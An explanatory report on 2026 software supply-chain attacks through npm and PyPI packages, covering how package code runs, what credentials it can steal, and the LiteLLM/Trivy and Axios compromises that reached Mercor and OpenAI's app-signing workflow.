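# Software supply-chain attacks on AI companies through developer packages

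## How a developer package gets access to an employee's machine

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into a third-party component that the target's staff already use, and the staff install it themselves. During 2026, malicious releases of open-source packages reached several AI companies this way, including OpenAI, the French model developer Mistral AI, and Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training data. Attackers usually want the passwords, keys and tokens on an engineer's laptop or on the servers that build the company's software. With these credentials, an attacker can act as the engineer and may not need to find another flaw.

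### Registries and dependency trees

Programmers write only part of the code they ship. For common jobs, such as sending a web request or calling a language model, they download a package, a bundle of reusable code that somebody else wrote and published. A package registry is a public store of such bundles. The two that matter here are npm, for JavaScript (the language of web pages and of many command-line tools), and PyPI, for Python, the main language of machine learning. Developers fetch packages with a package manager, a program that picks a version, downloads it and puts it in place. Confusingly, npm is the name of both the registry and its standard package manager. The registry holds over 3.57 million packages and serves 7.09 billion downloads a week, according to Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*

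Almost anyone can publish to the package registry. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) explained that a person who opens an account can upload a package with a single command, and that the upload need not match the project's public source code. An attacker with publishing rights can therefore release code that never appeared on the project's GitHub page, where other developers might have noticed it. Seven years later, Guo and colleagues found that there was still no mandatory scan before publication.

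The packages a program uses depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and together they form the program's dependency tree. The developer chooses the direct dependencies by name. The package manager fetches the rest, called transitive dependencies, and few people ever look at them. *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of is-number, a package that only checks whether a value is a number. It has four contributors and had gone six years without an update, yet it is in the dependency chain of ESLint, a popular code checker. A user asking its maintainer to merge some improvements put its downloads at 69 million a week.

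The size of a dependency tree depends on which packages are counted. Using npm data up to April 2018, Zimmermann and colleagues found that anyone who installs an average package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people with the right to publish them. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) found that the median GitHub project in a September 2023 dataset had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies in the finished product, or 23 and 848 when tools used only for writing and testing were included. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, December 2025) found an average of 83.7 dependencies, including development tools, for 50 popular npm packages, against 10.2 for 50 popular PyPI packages. The counts that include development tools are the relevant ones for theft from laptops, because a test runner or code formatter runs on the engineer's machine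 even if it never ships to customers.

Trust also concentrates in few hands. In the 2018 data, 20 maintainer accounts together reached more than half of all npm packages.

### Version ranges, pinning and lockfiles

A project often specifies a range of acceptable versions for a dependency, such as any release from 1.2.0 up to but not including 2.0.0, and npm normally picks the newest release that fits. npm writes a range of this kind by default when a developer adds a package. Ranges rely on a convention called semantic versioning, which reserves the first number for changes that break existing programs, the second for new features and the third for bug fixes, so every release in the range should be safe to accept. A security fix therefore reaches thousands of projects without any action by their developers, and so does a malicious release that its publisher has numbered as a bug fix.

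Pinning replaces the range with one exact version or content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. An engineer can pin the dependencies that her own project names, but the ranges further down the tree are set in other people's packages. A lockfile covers those too by recording the exact version and hash of every dependency in the tree, so a colleague who installs the project later gets the same files. He et al. point out that a package cannot pass its lockfile on to the projects that use it, and that the ranges apply again whenever someone regenerates the lockfile from scratch.

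Everyday commands can also bypass the lockfile. The blog post *npm's defaults are bad* (March 2026) complained that npm's ordinary install command rewrites the lockfile when it doesn't match the project file, and that many developers never discover the stricter command that doesn't. It also criticized npx, a companion program that downloads a tool and runs it immediately, without a lockfile. AI coding agents increasingly run npx commands.

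### When package code runs, and with what rights

Malicious code in a package does nothing until something runs it, and the earliest that can happen is during installation. A JavaScript package may contain install scripts, which run automatically when the package manager installs it. Legitimate packages use them for tasks such as compiling a component for the user's processor. Until July 2026, the package manager npm ran these scripts by default for every package in a project's dependency tree. GitHub, the code-hosting company that owns npm, then announced version 12 in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This version runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project has approved them. The new default also covers some less obvious routes. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) described one in which a dependency fetched directly from a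 source repository could execute code even if the user had turned scripts off. The attacks of spring 2026 happened under the old default, which still applies on machines with older versions of npm.

Only 2.2% of npm packages (33,249) had install scripts in a registry snapshot from 7 June 2021, according to *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021). Guo and colleagues still relied on this figure in 2026. Install scripts are a risk even though they are rare, because a dependency tree of several hundred packages may well contain a few with scripts, and an attacker who controls a package can add a script if it has none.

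A Python package comes either as a wheel, which is ready to use, or as a source distribution, which the user's machine has to build first. *Install script allowlists* (2026), a survey of package managers, explains that wheels conventionally have no install-time hooks, while a source distribution may run its own build code on the user's machine. In many packages, that code is in a file called setup.py. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (2021) found that 51% of PyPI packages used one. Until a fix in version 25.0 of pip, Python's standard package manager, a malicious wheel could also run code at the end of the installation by overwriting part of pip.

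Malicious code that does not run at installation can run at import, when a program loads the package. *DONAPI* (2024), a paper on detecting malicious npm packages, notes that loading a package executes its setup code. The developer does not need to call any particular function, and turning off install scripts does not stop this code from running.

A package can also run code when Python starts. At each startup, Python reads path files in the folder where packages are installed. These files normally list other places to look for code, but Python also executes certain lines in them. If a package includes a path file with such lines, its code runs whenever anyone starts Python in that environment, even if no program imports the package.

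In all these cases, the code normally runs with the rights of whoever started the process, which on a laptop is the engineer. Guo and colleagues say this includes access to files, the network, and environment variables, which are named settings that a system passes to its programs and in which developers often keep keys. Zimmermann and colleagues add that JavaScript does not separate privileges between packages, so a number-checking function has the same access as the application that uses it. The attacker does not need an administrator's password, because the engineer's own account can already read most of what is worth stealing.

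### Build servers, tokens and trusted publishing

Continuous integration (CI) workflows also install packages. These automated jobs test, build, sign or publish software, often on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running them. When an engineer submits a change, the service typically starts a clean machine, copies the project onto it, installs the dependencies and runs the job. If one of those dependencies is malicious, its code runs on the same machine as any credentials the job uses.

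Most of these are bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever holds a copy. The owner may have needed a password and a second factor to create the token, but the service doesn't require either when the token is used. For years, publishing a package from a workflow normally meant storing such a token in the project's GitHub settings. According to *npm's defaults are bad*, npm revoked its oldest type of token in December 2025 and capped the life of the newer type at 90 days, and many maintainers looked for ways around the renewals instead of switching to something better.

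Trusted publishing is safer than publishing a package with a stored password or key. It lets a named CI workflow publish using OIDC (OpenID Connect) tokens, which are short-lived identity tokens. The maintainer first registers the project's repository and workflow with the package registry. At release time, the workflow requests an OIDC token from GitHub, which signs it and includes the names of the repository and workflow. The workflow passes the token to the registry, which checks the signature, compares the names with the registered ones, and returns a publishing credential that soon expires. The project's settings therefore contain no publishing token to steal, but malicious code running inside the approved workflow may be able to request the same credential. The maintainer, or anyone who has captured the maintainer's account, can also switch trusted publishing off. *npm's defaults are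 bad* criticizes the lack of any signal to the package's users when this happens.

Releases from a workflow can also carry a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source repository and workflow built the package. Users can check it to confirm that a release came from the project's own build system, but it doesn't show that the code is safe. *Install script allowlists* makes the same point about package signatures, which establish who published a package but not what it does. If an attacker gets malicious code into the project's workflow, the resulting release will still carry a genuine attestation.

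### Four ways to take over or imitate a package

Deliberately malicious packages made up 49% of vulnerability reports for npm and 14% for PyPI between 2017 and January 2025, according to *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025). These figures show that attempts have become routine, but they are a poor guide to damage because a package that nobody installed counts as much as the takeover of a popular one.

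An attacker who gains a maintainer's publishing rights can release malicious versions of a package. In September 2025 an attacker used a phishing message to get into one npm maintainer's account, then published malicious versions of 18 popular libraries (Peruma, Choy and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development*). Zahan and colleagues found 2,818 maintainers, who together owned 8,494 packages, whose email addresses belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy. The buyer could receive the password-reset message and take over the account, unless the maintainer had set up a second factor. In the event-stream case of 2018, the attacker persuaded the maintainer to grant publishing rights, then removed the maintainer from the project.

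Malware on an infected machine can steal a publishing token and use it to release a malicious version of another package, without the attacker ever logging in. That release then infects more machines. npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, an old notice on its now-closed blog, warned that a package could copy itself into its victim's other packages this way. The Shai-Hulud worm later did so, using tokens it stole from CI environments.

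An attacker can publish a malicious package without the maintainer's credentials by subverting the project's automated release workflow. In a July 2026 account of recent attacks, GitHub described two common techniques. In the first, an outsider proposes a change to the project, and a carelessly configured workflow runs the outsider's code with the project's privileges. The second, cache poisoning, exploits the shared cache where workflows save files to avoid repeated downloads. An attacker who controls a minor workflow can leave altered files there for the release workflow to use. GitHub tightened its defaults against both techniques in June 2026.

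An attacker can get a malicious package installed without a break-in by giving it a confusing name. In typosquatting, the name is a likely misspelling of a popular package's name. Dependency confusion targets companies that keep private packages for internal use. The attacker publishes a public package under the same name as a private one, and the package manager may fetch the public one instead. Guo and colleagues cite a classification of 1,232 documented attacks that distinguishes 13 mechanisms of name confusion.

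### What a thief finds

The contents of an AI engineer's laptop vary with the engineer's role, and a well-run build server should hold only what its build jobs need. The table lists the common credentials. What each one gives access to depends on the permissions its owner gave it.

| Credential | Where it often sits | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Git's saved logins; the environment of a CI workflow | Private source code. With write permission, also the power to change code and to start workflows that hold further secrets |
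| npm or PyPI token | A settings file in the home folder; CI secrets | New releases of every package that the token covers, and so the machines of that package's users |
| Cloud keys | A credentials file or environment variables | Storage, databases and rented processors, which at an AI company can include training data and model weights |
| SSH key (for remote logins) | The home folder, sometimes behind a passphrase | Servers and code repositories that accept the key |
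| Browser session | Cookies in the browser's profile | Email, chat and internal websites where the engineer is already logged in, often with no new password or second factor |
| Model-provider API key | Environment variables or a project's settings file | Use of AI models at the company's expense, and on some services the files stored there |
| Coding-agent login | A settings file or the system's password store | The engineer's agent account and the services connected to it. Saved sessions nearby may contain source code and pasted secrets |
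| Code-signing certificate | A build server's secret store | The ability to mark an application as the company's own, so that operating systems accept it as genuine |

An attacker can steal a registry token without reading it off the disk. *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the security company Socket on a less noticeable method, in which a tampered project file makes the package manager send a valid token to a different host.

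In May 2026, GitHub confirmed the theft of around 4,000 of its internal repositories, which showed how much attackers can reach through one developer's access. *This week in package management* (2026) relays a report by The Register that the thieves got in through a poisoned extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor.

### An invented example

Suppose Ines, an engineer at an AI company, maintains an internal website where colleagues compare model outputs. She builds its pages with a web tool. The web tool depends on a bundler, the bundler on a file watcher, the file watcher on a path matcher, and the path matcher on a twelve-line package that pads numbers with zeros. Ines has never heard of that last package. Her laptop has npm 11, which still runs install scripts. At most of the steps below, someone could have stopped the attack or limited the loss.

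1. At 09:10 the maintainer of the padding package types a password and a one-time code into a fake npm login page. The attacker uses both at once, gets into the account and publishes version 2.3.5. *Break point:* a login that required a physical security key would have kept the attacker out, because the key does not respond to a fake site.

2. At 10:40 Ines updates the web tool and everything beneath it. Her lockfile had held the padding package at 2.3.4, but the path matcher accepts any release that begins with 2, so npm picks 2.3.5 and writes it into the lockfile. *Break point:* a minimum release age of one day, a setting that makes the package manager refuse anything newer, would have left her with 2.3.4. Her colleague Tom installs the same project five minutes later from the old lockfile, with the strict command, and comes to no harm.

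3. npm runs the new version's install script under Ines's account. *Break point:* npm 12 would have skipped the script. The attacker could still have put the same code in the body of the package, where it would have run the next time Ines started the web tool.

4. The script searches her home folder and environment variables and finds a GitHub token. She created it last year, for all her repositories, with no expiry date. *Break point:* had she worked in a container, an isolated environment with access to the project's folder and little else, the script would have found no token.

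5. The script sends the token to a server that the attacker rents, in what looks like an ordinary encrypted web request. The installation finishes normally and the web tool works. *Break point:* a firewall that permits only known destinations would have blocked the request.

6. At 11:30 a security researcher reports the release and npm removes it. The exposure window, the time during which anyone could download the malicious version, was two hours and twenty minutes. Removal protects the next person to install the package. It does nothing about Ines's token, which still works.

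7. At 13:00 the attacker uses the token to copy the company's private repositories. *Break point:* a token limited to the website's repository would have exposed only that one. The company also had an hour and a half after the removal in which to search its lockfiles for version 2.3.5, find Ines's laptop and rotate the token, that is, revoke it and issue a new one.

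## LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package for working with language models. They had stolen a publishing token from LiteLLM's build servers through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used. The attack affected companies including Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### What LiteLLM does

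Each language model provider has its own interface and issues its own API keys. BerriAI's LiteLLM gives developers one interface to more than 100 models, so they can change provider without rewriting their programs. Some developers load it as a library in their own software. A company can also run it as a gateway, a central server that receives all its model requests. The gateway picks the provider, attaches the right key and forwards the request, so it needs a key for every provider the company uses.

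The security company Trend Micro concluded that the attackers had not specifically targeted AI infrastructure. Their campaign reached LiteLLM as it spread from one developer tool to the next. Access to LiteLLM was still valuable because the gateway held many API keys and cloud credentials.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM's publishing token

Trivy is an open-source scanner from the company Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their CI workflows.

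In late February 2026, an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole a GitHub token from the Trivy project, according to Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*. The bot exploited a misconfigured workflow that ran outsiders' code with the project's own privileges. Aqua Security rotated the project's credentials on 1 March, according to the company timeline reproduced by TechNadu, but did not replace them all at once, so anyone who still had a working credential might have been able to read the new ones. Aqua later conceded that this may have happened, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). SOCRadar, a threat intelligence vendor, believes that the group TeamPCP did not carry out the February theft and only used the access that remained afterward.

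At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, TeamPCP used that access to move Trivy's version tags. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to one state of a project's code, and anyone with sufficient rights can repoint it. SOCRadar reports that the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub Actions, and all seven on a companion component that installs it. Workflows set to use a version they had used for months now received malicious code. Four minutes later, the attackers released a malicious build of the scanner, version 0.69.4. Microsoft (2026) also found that the attack hit all three components.

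*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains how the Trivy compromise reached LiteLLM. The project's workflow did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it fetched the malicious one. Every step, from testing to publishing, ran in one shared environment, and its environment variables included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI. Trivy did not need these credentials, but the malicious version could read them during an ordinary scan.

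The attackers then uploaded their releases straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release workflow, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM at first suspected that they had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. Dholakia and Jaff later attributed the uploads to a publishing credential stolen from the build environment. Their explanation is more likely, because PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the uploads to an API token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its GitHub repository.

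### What the malware did

In version 1.82.7, the attackers put their code in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Thirteen minutes later they published 1.82.8, which kept a payload there and added a path file that ran the malware every time Python started. A machine's owner might not have known that LiteLLM was installed, because other AI development tools can install it as a dependency. SOCRadar names DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI among them.

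According to LiteLLM, the malware looked for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a longer list of files that includes cryptocurrency wallets and command histories, where people sometimes leave passwords. SOCRadar adds that on CI machines the malware also searched memory for secrets that GitHub Actions hides from its logs.

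The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. According to SOCRadar, if this upload failed, the malware created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the data there. It also installed a backdoor that could fetch more programs, and tried to spread through any Kubernetes cluster it could reach. Uninstalling the package would not have been enough, so LiteLLM told anyone who had run either version to replace every credential on the machine.

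Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle for running the gateway, were not affected because the image pins its dependencies and never fetched the malicious releases. LiteLLM says its hosted service was not affected either.

A bug exposed the malware by making the path file in 1.82.8 start Python processes that kept starting more until the machine crashed. Engineers at FutureSearch traced one such crash to LiteLLM at 11:48 UTC, according to the security company Integrity360. They were the first to report the malware to PyPI, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). By 13:03, someone using the project owner's account had closed the public discussion on GitHub, and hundreds of bots were filling it with spam. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the account.

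### The date and the exposure window

LiteLLM's notice dates the attack to 24 March, with the first upload at 10:39 UTC. Some accounts give 27 March, probably because they confuse it with the attack on telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs noted that the same campaign compromised telnyx on that date.

The length of the exposure window is harder to settle. LiteLLM says the releases were available for about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeated this. PyPI, which did the quarantining, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The other evidence supports PyPI:

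- PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. On LiteLLM's figure, the releases would have been unavailable by then.
- PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so 40 minutes would give only 68,000 even if every one of them had fetched a malicious version.

NHS Digital, which issues security alerts to England's health service, put the quarantine even later, at 13:38 UTC. If PyPI counted from the first upload, its figure implies a time of about 13:11.

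LiteLLM told users to treat installs up to 16:00 UTC as suspect. But its notice included scripts, contributed by volunteers, that by default searched build logs only up to 12:44. A company that ran them unchanged could have missed a build that installed the malware in the last half hour before the quarantine.

PyPI also used the download count to estimate that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installs were unpinned.

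LiteLLM paused its releases and hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to investigate. On 30 March it published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments, and it has since adopted trusted publishing. Attackers still published a malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026 by a separate route. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces that route to an exposed key.

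### Who TeamPCP is

The attackers call themselves TeamPCP. The group emerged in late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). SOCRadar describes it as financially motivated. Google tracks it as UNC6780, and other researchers have called it PCPcat, ShellForce and DeadCatx3.

The group uses credentials from one compromised project to get into the next. Besides Trivy, LiteLLM and telnyx, its spring campaign reached the security company Checkmarx's KICS scanner and the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden. In May it used a worm that spread through TanStack's npm packages.

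Attackers used some of the stolen credentials in further break-ins. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that the Trivy compromise had let attackers into a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud service, where they took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. SOCRadar, which relays this finding, also describes an alliance between TeamPCP and the ransomware operation Vect. The security company Sophos has confirmed at least one Vect attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. In July, the FBI issued an alert about the group and advised companies to rotate any credentials the malware could have reached.

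### The stolen archive

In August 2026, two security companies published analyses of what the attackers had collected. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153 GB compressed archive of 433,909 files obtained by Hudson Rock. Many of the files were dumps from CI runners, the machines that run CI workflows. Each dump contained the settings and secrets present while a job was running. Hudson Rock matched 118,829 dumps to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. CloudSEK, using its own sources, reported roughly 434,000 files and more than 2,500 organizations. The data appears to be genuine, since the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said he had confirmed it with several victims.

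Judging by the timestamps, most of the organizations in this haul must have lost their data through Trivy, as LiteLLM itself did. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organizations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) already appeared in the data before 24 March, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. Only about a hundred first appear on that day. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, eighteen minutes after the malicious build of Trivy came out. Hudson Rock's co-founder, however, told Help Net Security that the 40 minutes of malicious LiteLLM releases had produced the haul. SecurityWeek also blamed LiteLLM in a headline on 12 August, but two days later it published a new article titled "Trivy, Not LiteLLM Behind the 2,500 Org Compromise".

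A company is on these lists because an analyst believes at least one captured file came from its systems, which doesn't show that anyone used a credential from that file. According to SecurityWeek, CloudSEK warned that its figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and that each case needs independent checking.

The number of secrets listed beside a name is also a poor measure of damage. SOCRadar found one entry with 3,459 secrets from only six files, while Volkswagen appears with 2,242 workflow runs and no secrets. Some of the captured tokens would have expired within hours, but TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that other credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft.

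Analysts can also name the wrong company. In one dump, the engineer who started the job had an email address at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names pointed to AdsWizz, a subsidiary with its own infrastructure. Hudson Rock concluded that server names are better evidence than email addresses.

A company that isn't listed can't assume it is safe, because many dumps contain database passwords and cloud keys but nothing that identifies their owner. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, pointed out that nobody can warn these organizations. They have to check their own records to see whether they ran Trivy or LiteLLM on the days in question.

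AI credentials were a modest part of what the attackers took. SOCRadar's records list 157 organizations with exposed OpenAI API keys, compared with 321 with exposed Amazon cloud keys and 481 with exposed private keys.

### What happened at Mercor

On 31 March, Mercor confirmed that it had been breached in the LiteLLM attack and said that the attack had also reached several other companies. Mercor was three years old and valued at $10 billion at the time, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Its specialists come from fields such as medicine, law and literature.

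The extortion group Lapsus$, or someone using its name, listed Mercor on a website for stolen data and claimed to have about 4 TB. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, Mercor had not validated that figure or confirmed the full scope of the loss. In *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026), Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm looking for clients, said the attackers may have taken data including Slack messages, internal tickets, source code, API keys, candidates' profiles, and conversations between contractors and Mercor's AI systems. An extortionist gains from exaggerating and a law firm from a long list of losses, while a company facing lawsuits has reason to say little. It is firmly established that attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM and that the intrusion may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

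Mercor's customers reacted within days. Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI kept its projects running but began checking whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data. TechRepublic reported both responses, citing WIRED. Anthropic was also investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

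### Why a lab's methods can leak from a supplier

The labs were worried about more than personal data, because a supplier needs to know a lot about how its customer trains models. For example, a lab that wants its next model to be better at reviewing contracts might ask the supplier to hire lawyers, and send them a guide to what a good review contains. The lawyers write several thousand problems, reference answers and scoring sheets. Reviewers reject some of the work and explain why, and project managers discuss the lab's changing requests in chat.

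All of this sits on the supplier's systems. A competitor that obtained it would learn which skill the lab was working on, how it defined success and where its current model still failed. It could also train a model on the finished problems without paying for them. Because the thief would not need to enter the lab's network, the lab's security team would have no logs of the theft. Rotating credentials would not help, since the lab cannot replace a training method the way it replaces a key. Because Mercor works for several competing labs, one intrusion there could expose material from all of them.

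None of the companies had confirmed a loss of this kind in the reports of April 2026. OpenAI's investigation was into exactly this possibility.

### Lawsuits and Meta's pause

The first class action, on behalf of more than 40,000 people, came within days of Mercor's announcement. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that there were at least seven by 23 April. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. If the screenshots were exposed, they could also show the labs' projects, since contractors did the work on those computers.

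Several of the complaints concern Mercor's ordinary business rather than the break-in. Plaintiffs say the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it used recorded interviews to train AI models. They also say it trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits and that it complied with all relevant laws. Its investigation with outside forensic experts was still under way on 23 April, and Meta confirmed that its work with Mercor remained on hold.

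## Axios and OpenAI's app-signing workflow, March 2026

On 31 March 2026, a week after the LiteLLM attack, an attacker published two malicious releases of Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send web requests. One of them ran inside the automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI concluded that the attacker had probably not taken its code-signing certificate, but replaced the certificate anyway. Mac users had until 8 May to update ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and both versions of the coding tool Codex.

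### How the attackers deceived the maintainer

Axios's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, described the deception in a post-mortem on GitHub. Solar Designer (2026) copied the main parts to a security mailing list in *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. About two weeks before the malicious releases, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted Saayman. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with a plausible name, where the channels contained LinkedIn posts and the members seemed to include the company's staff and other open-source maintainers.

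They then scheduled a Microsoft Teams video call, apparently with several people. During the call, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, assuming it had to do with Teams, but it was a remote-access trojan (RAT), a program that lets somebody else operate the computer.

On the day of the attack, Saayman could not explain how anyone got into his npm account, because he had two-factor authentication on. He suggested that the attacker had used a recovery code. The RAT is a better explanation, since an attacker who controls a computer can use any account its owner is already logged in to.

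It is less clear which credential the attackers used to publish. United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*, drawing on the security company Huntress, says they used a long-lived npm token, and that Axios's workflow used this token for every release, even where the project had set up trusted publishing. But according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026), the registry's records show that the last clean release, 1.14.0, came through trusted publishing instead.

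Either way, the attackers bypassed the project's workflow and published directly from Saayman's account. Trusted publishing did not prevent this because npm still accepted manual releases. The registry entry for the malicious 1.14.1 lacked the trusted-publishing record and showed a new email address for Saayman. Anyone who compared it with the previous entry could have spotted the problem, but npm did not warn people who installed the package.

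### What the two releases installed

The attackers put the malware in a separate package called plain-crypto-js, a copy of the well-known encryption library crypto-js, and left Axios's own code unchanged. They published a harmless version of the package at 05:57 UTC on 30 March and the malicious version at 23:59. Microsoft (2026) believes the harmless version was meant to give the package a history and make it look less suspicious.

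At 00:21 on 31 March, the attackers published Axios 1.14.1, which listed plain-crypto-js as a dependency. Version 0.30.4, for projects on the older 0.x line, followed at about 01:00. Axios never loaded the new dependency. The attackers only needed npm to install it and run its install script.

The script downloaded a remote-access trojan for the machine's operating system and started it in the background. It then deleted itself and replaced the package's description file with a clean copy, so an engineer who inspected the folder later would have found no trace of an install script.

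The LiteLLM malware collected passwords and keys as soon as it ran, but the RAT worked differently. Datadog Security Labs found that it first sent the attackers a list of the files in a few folders, including the home folder, then contacted their server every 60 seconds for instructions. The attackers could tell it to list other folders, run scripts or start more programs. Joshua Wright of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said in CyberScoop's *Attack on axios software developer tool threatens widespread compromises* that the Axios malware scraped credentials as soon as someone installed it. The analyses by Google, Microsoft and Datadog don't describe any automatic credential theft.

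The malware also had bugs. On Linux, the RAT crashed in containers and CI jobs after sending the file list. On Windows, it was set to run again at each login but never started its remote-control function. Datadog reported no similar bug in the Mac version.

### The exposure window and the downloads

The malicious releases were available for about three hours. According to the maintainers' timeline, npm removed them at 03:15 UTC. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), Google's report on the attack, gives 03:20, and Datadog gives about 03:40. The differences matter little because npm had removed or replaced plain-crypto-js by 03:29, and the Axios releases could not install the malware without it.

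Infections began quickly. Sophos' *Axios npm package compromised to deploy malware* reports the first activity on customers' machines at about 00:45 and widespread impact by 01:00.

The attackers used Saayman's GitHub account to delete other people's warnings, which slowed the response. A second maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, could not lock out the account because it had higher permissions. DigitalBrainJS alerted the community and contacted npm.

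Estimates of Axios's popularity vary widely. Larsen and colleagues give over 100 million weekly downloads for one affected package and 83 million for the other, apparently meaning the 1.x and 0.x lines. Microsoft gives over 70 million for Axios as a whole. Datadog's figure of over 3 million is hard to reconcile with the others, especially since Datadog also counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on Axios.

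Wright estimated that the malicious versions had about 600,000 downloads. Axios normally gets about 100 million downloads a week, or 1.8 million in three hours, so the estimate implies that about a third of downloads in that time were of a malicious version. That is plausible, given that PyPI put the unpinned share of LiteLLM installs at 40% to 50%. But PyPI counted actual downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases, whereas Wright extrapolated from the length of the exposure window.

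### Why Google blamed North Korea

Google attributed the attack on the day it happened to UNC1069, its label for a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Larsen and colleagues had two main reasons:

- **The malware.** They identified the RAT as a new version of WAVESHAPER, a program they had previously attributed to UNC1069. Both versions contact their server in the same pattern, identify themselves as the same unusual web browser, and store further programs in the same folders.
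- **The servers.** Someone had connected to the attack's server through a particular VPN machine that UNC1069 had used before. Google had also linked neighboring servers to the group's earlier operations.

Other companies reached similar conclusions but used their own names for the attackers. Microsoft blamed Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that it says overlaps with UNC1069. Sophos said NICKEL GLADSTONE, a group that raises money for the North Korean government, was highly likely to be responsible. In *STARDUST CHOLLIMA Likely Compromises Axios npm Package*, CrowdStrike expressed only moderate confidence in its attribution because the server evidence also pointed to a second North Korean group.

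These companies all examined the same malware and the same server, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be. Saayman's account adds a different kind of evidence, because he said the approach to him matched a method that Google had documented in Inman and Hernandez (2026), *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering*. That report came out in February, so an imitator could have read it too. Still, the case for North Korea is strong, and the main doubt is which group did it.

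There is no evidence that the attackers were targeting OpenAI. CrowdStrike called the intended targets unclear and thought the motive was probably money, since the group often targets cryptocurrency. Google and Datadog considered the attack unrelated to TeamPCP. In June, Microsoft (2026) attributed another npm attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence. That attack affected more than 140 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents.

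### Code signing and notarization

OpenAI was concerned that a thief could make a fake ChatGPT app that Macs would accept as genuine. For apps downloaded outside Apple's App Store, macOS relies on two separate checks, one that identifies the developer and one that looks for malware.

1. The developer obtains a Developer ID certificate from Apple. It links the developer's name to a public key, and the developer keeps the matching private key secret. People often call the pair "the certificate", but only the private key is worth stealing.
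2. The developer's build system computes a fingerprint of the finished app and signs it with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key. If someone changes the app afterward, the check fails.
3. The developer sends the signed app to Apple for notarization. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* describes this as an automated scan for malicious content and signing problems, which usually takes less than an hour. If the scan finds nothing, Apple issues a ticket for the app and publishes it online.
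4. When a user first opens the app, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper checks the signature and looks for the ticket. If both are in order, it asks the user to confirm. According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, users can override a refusal unless their organization has restricted this.

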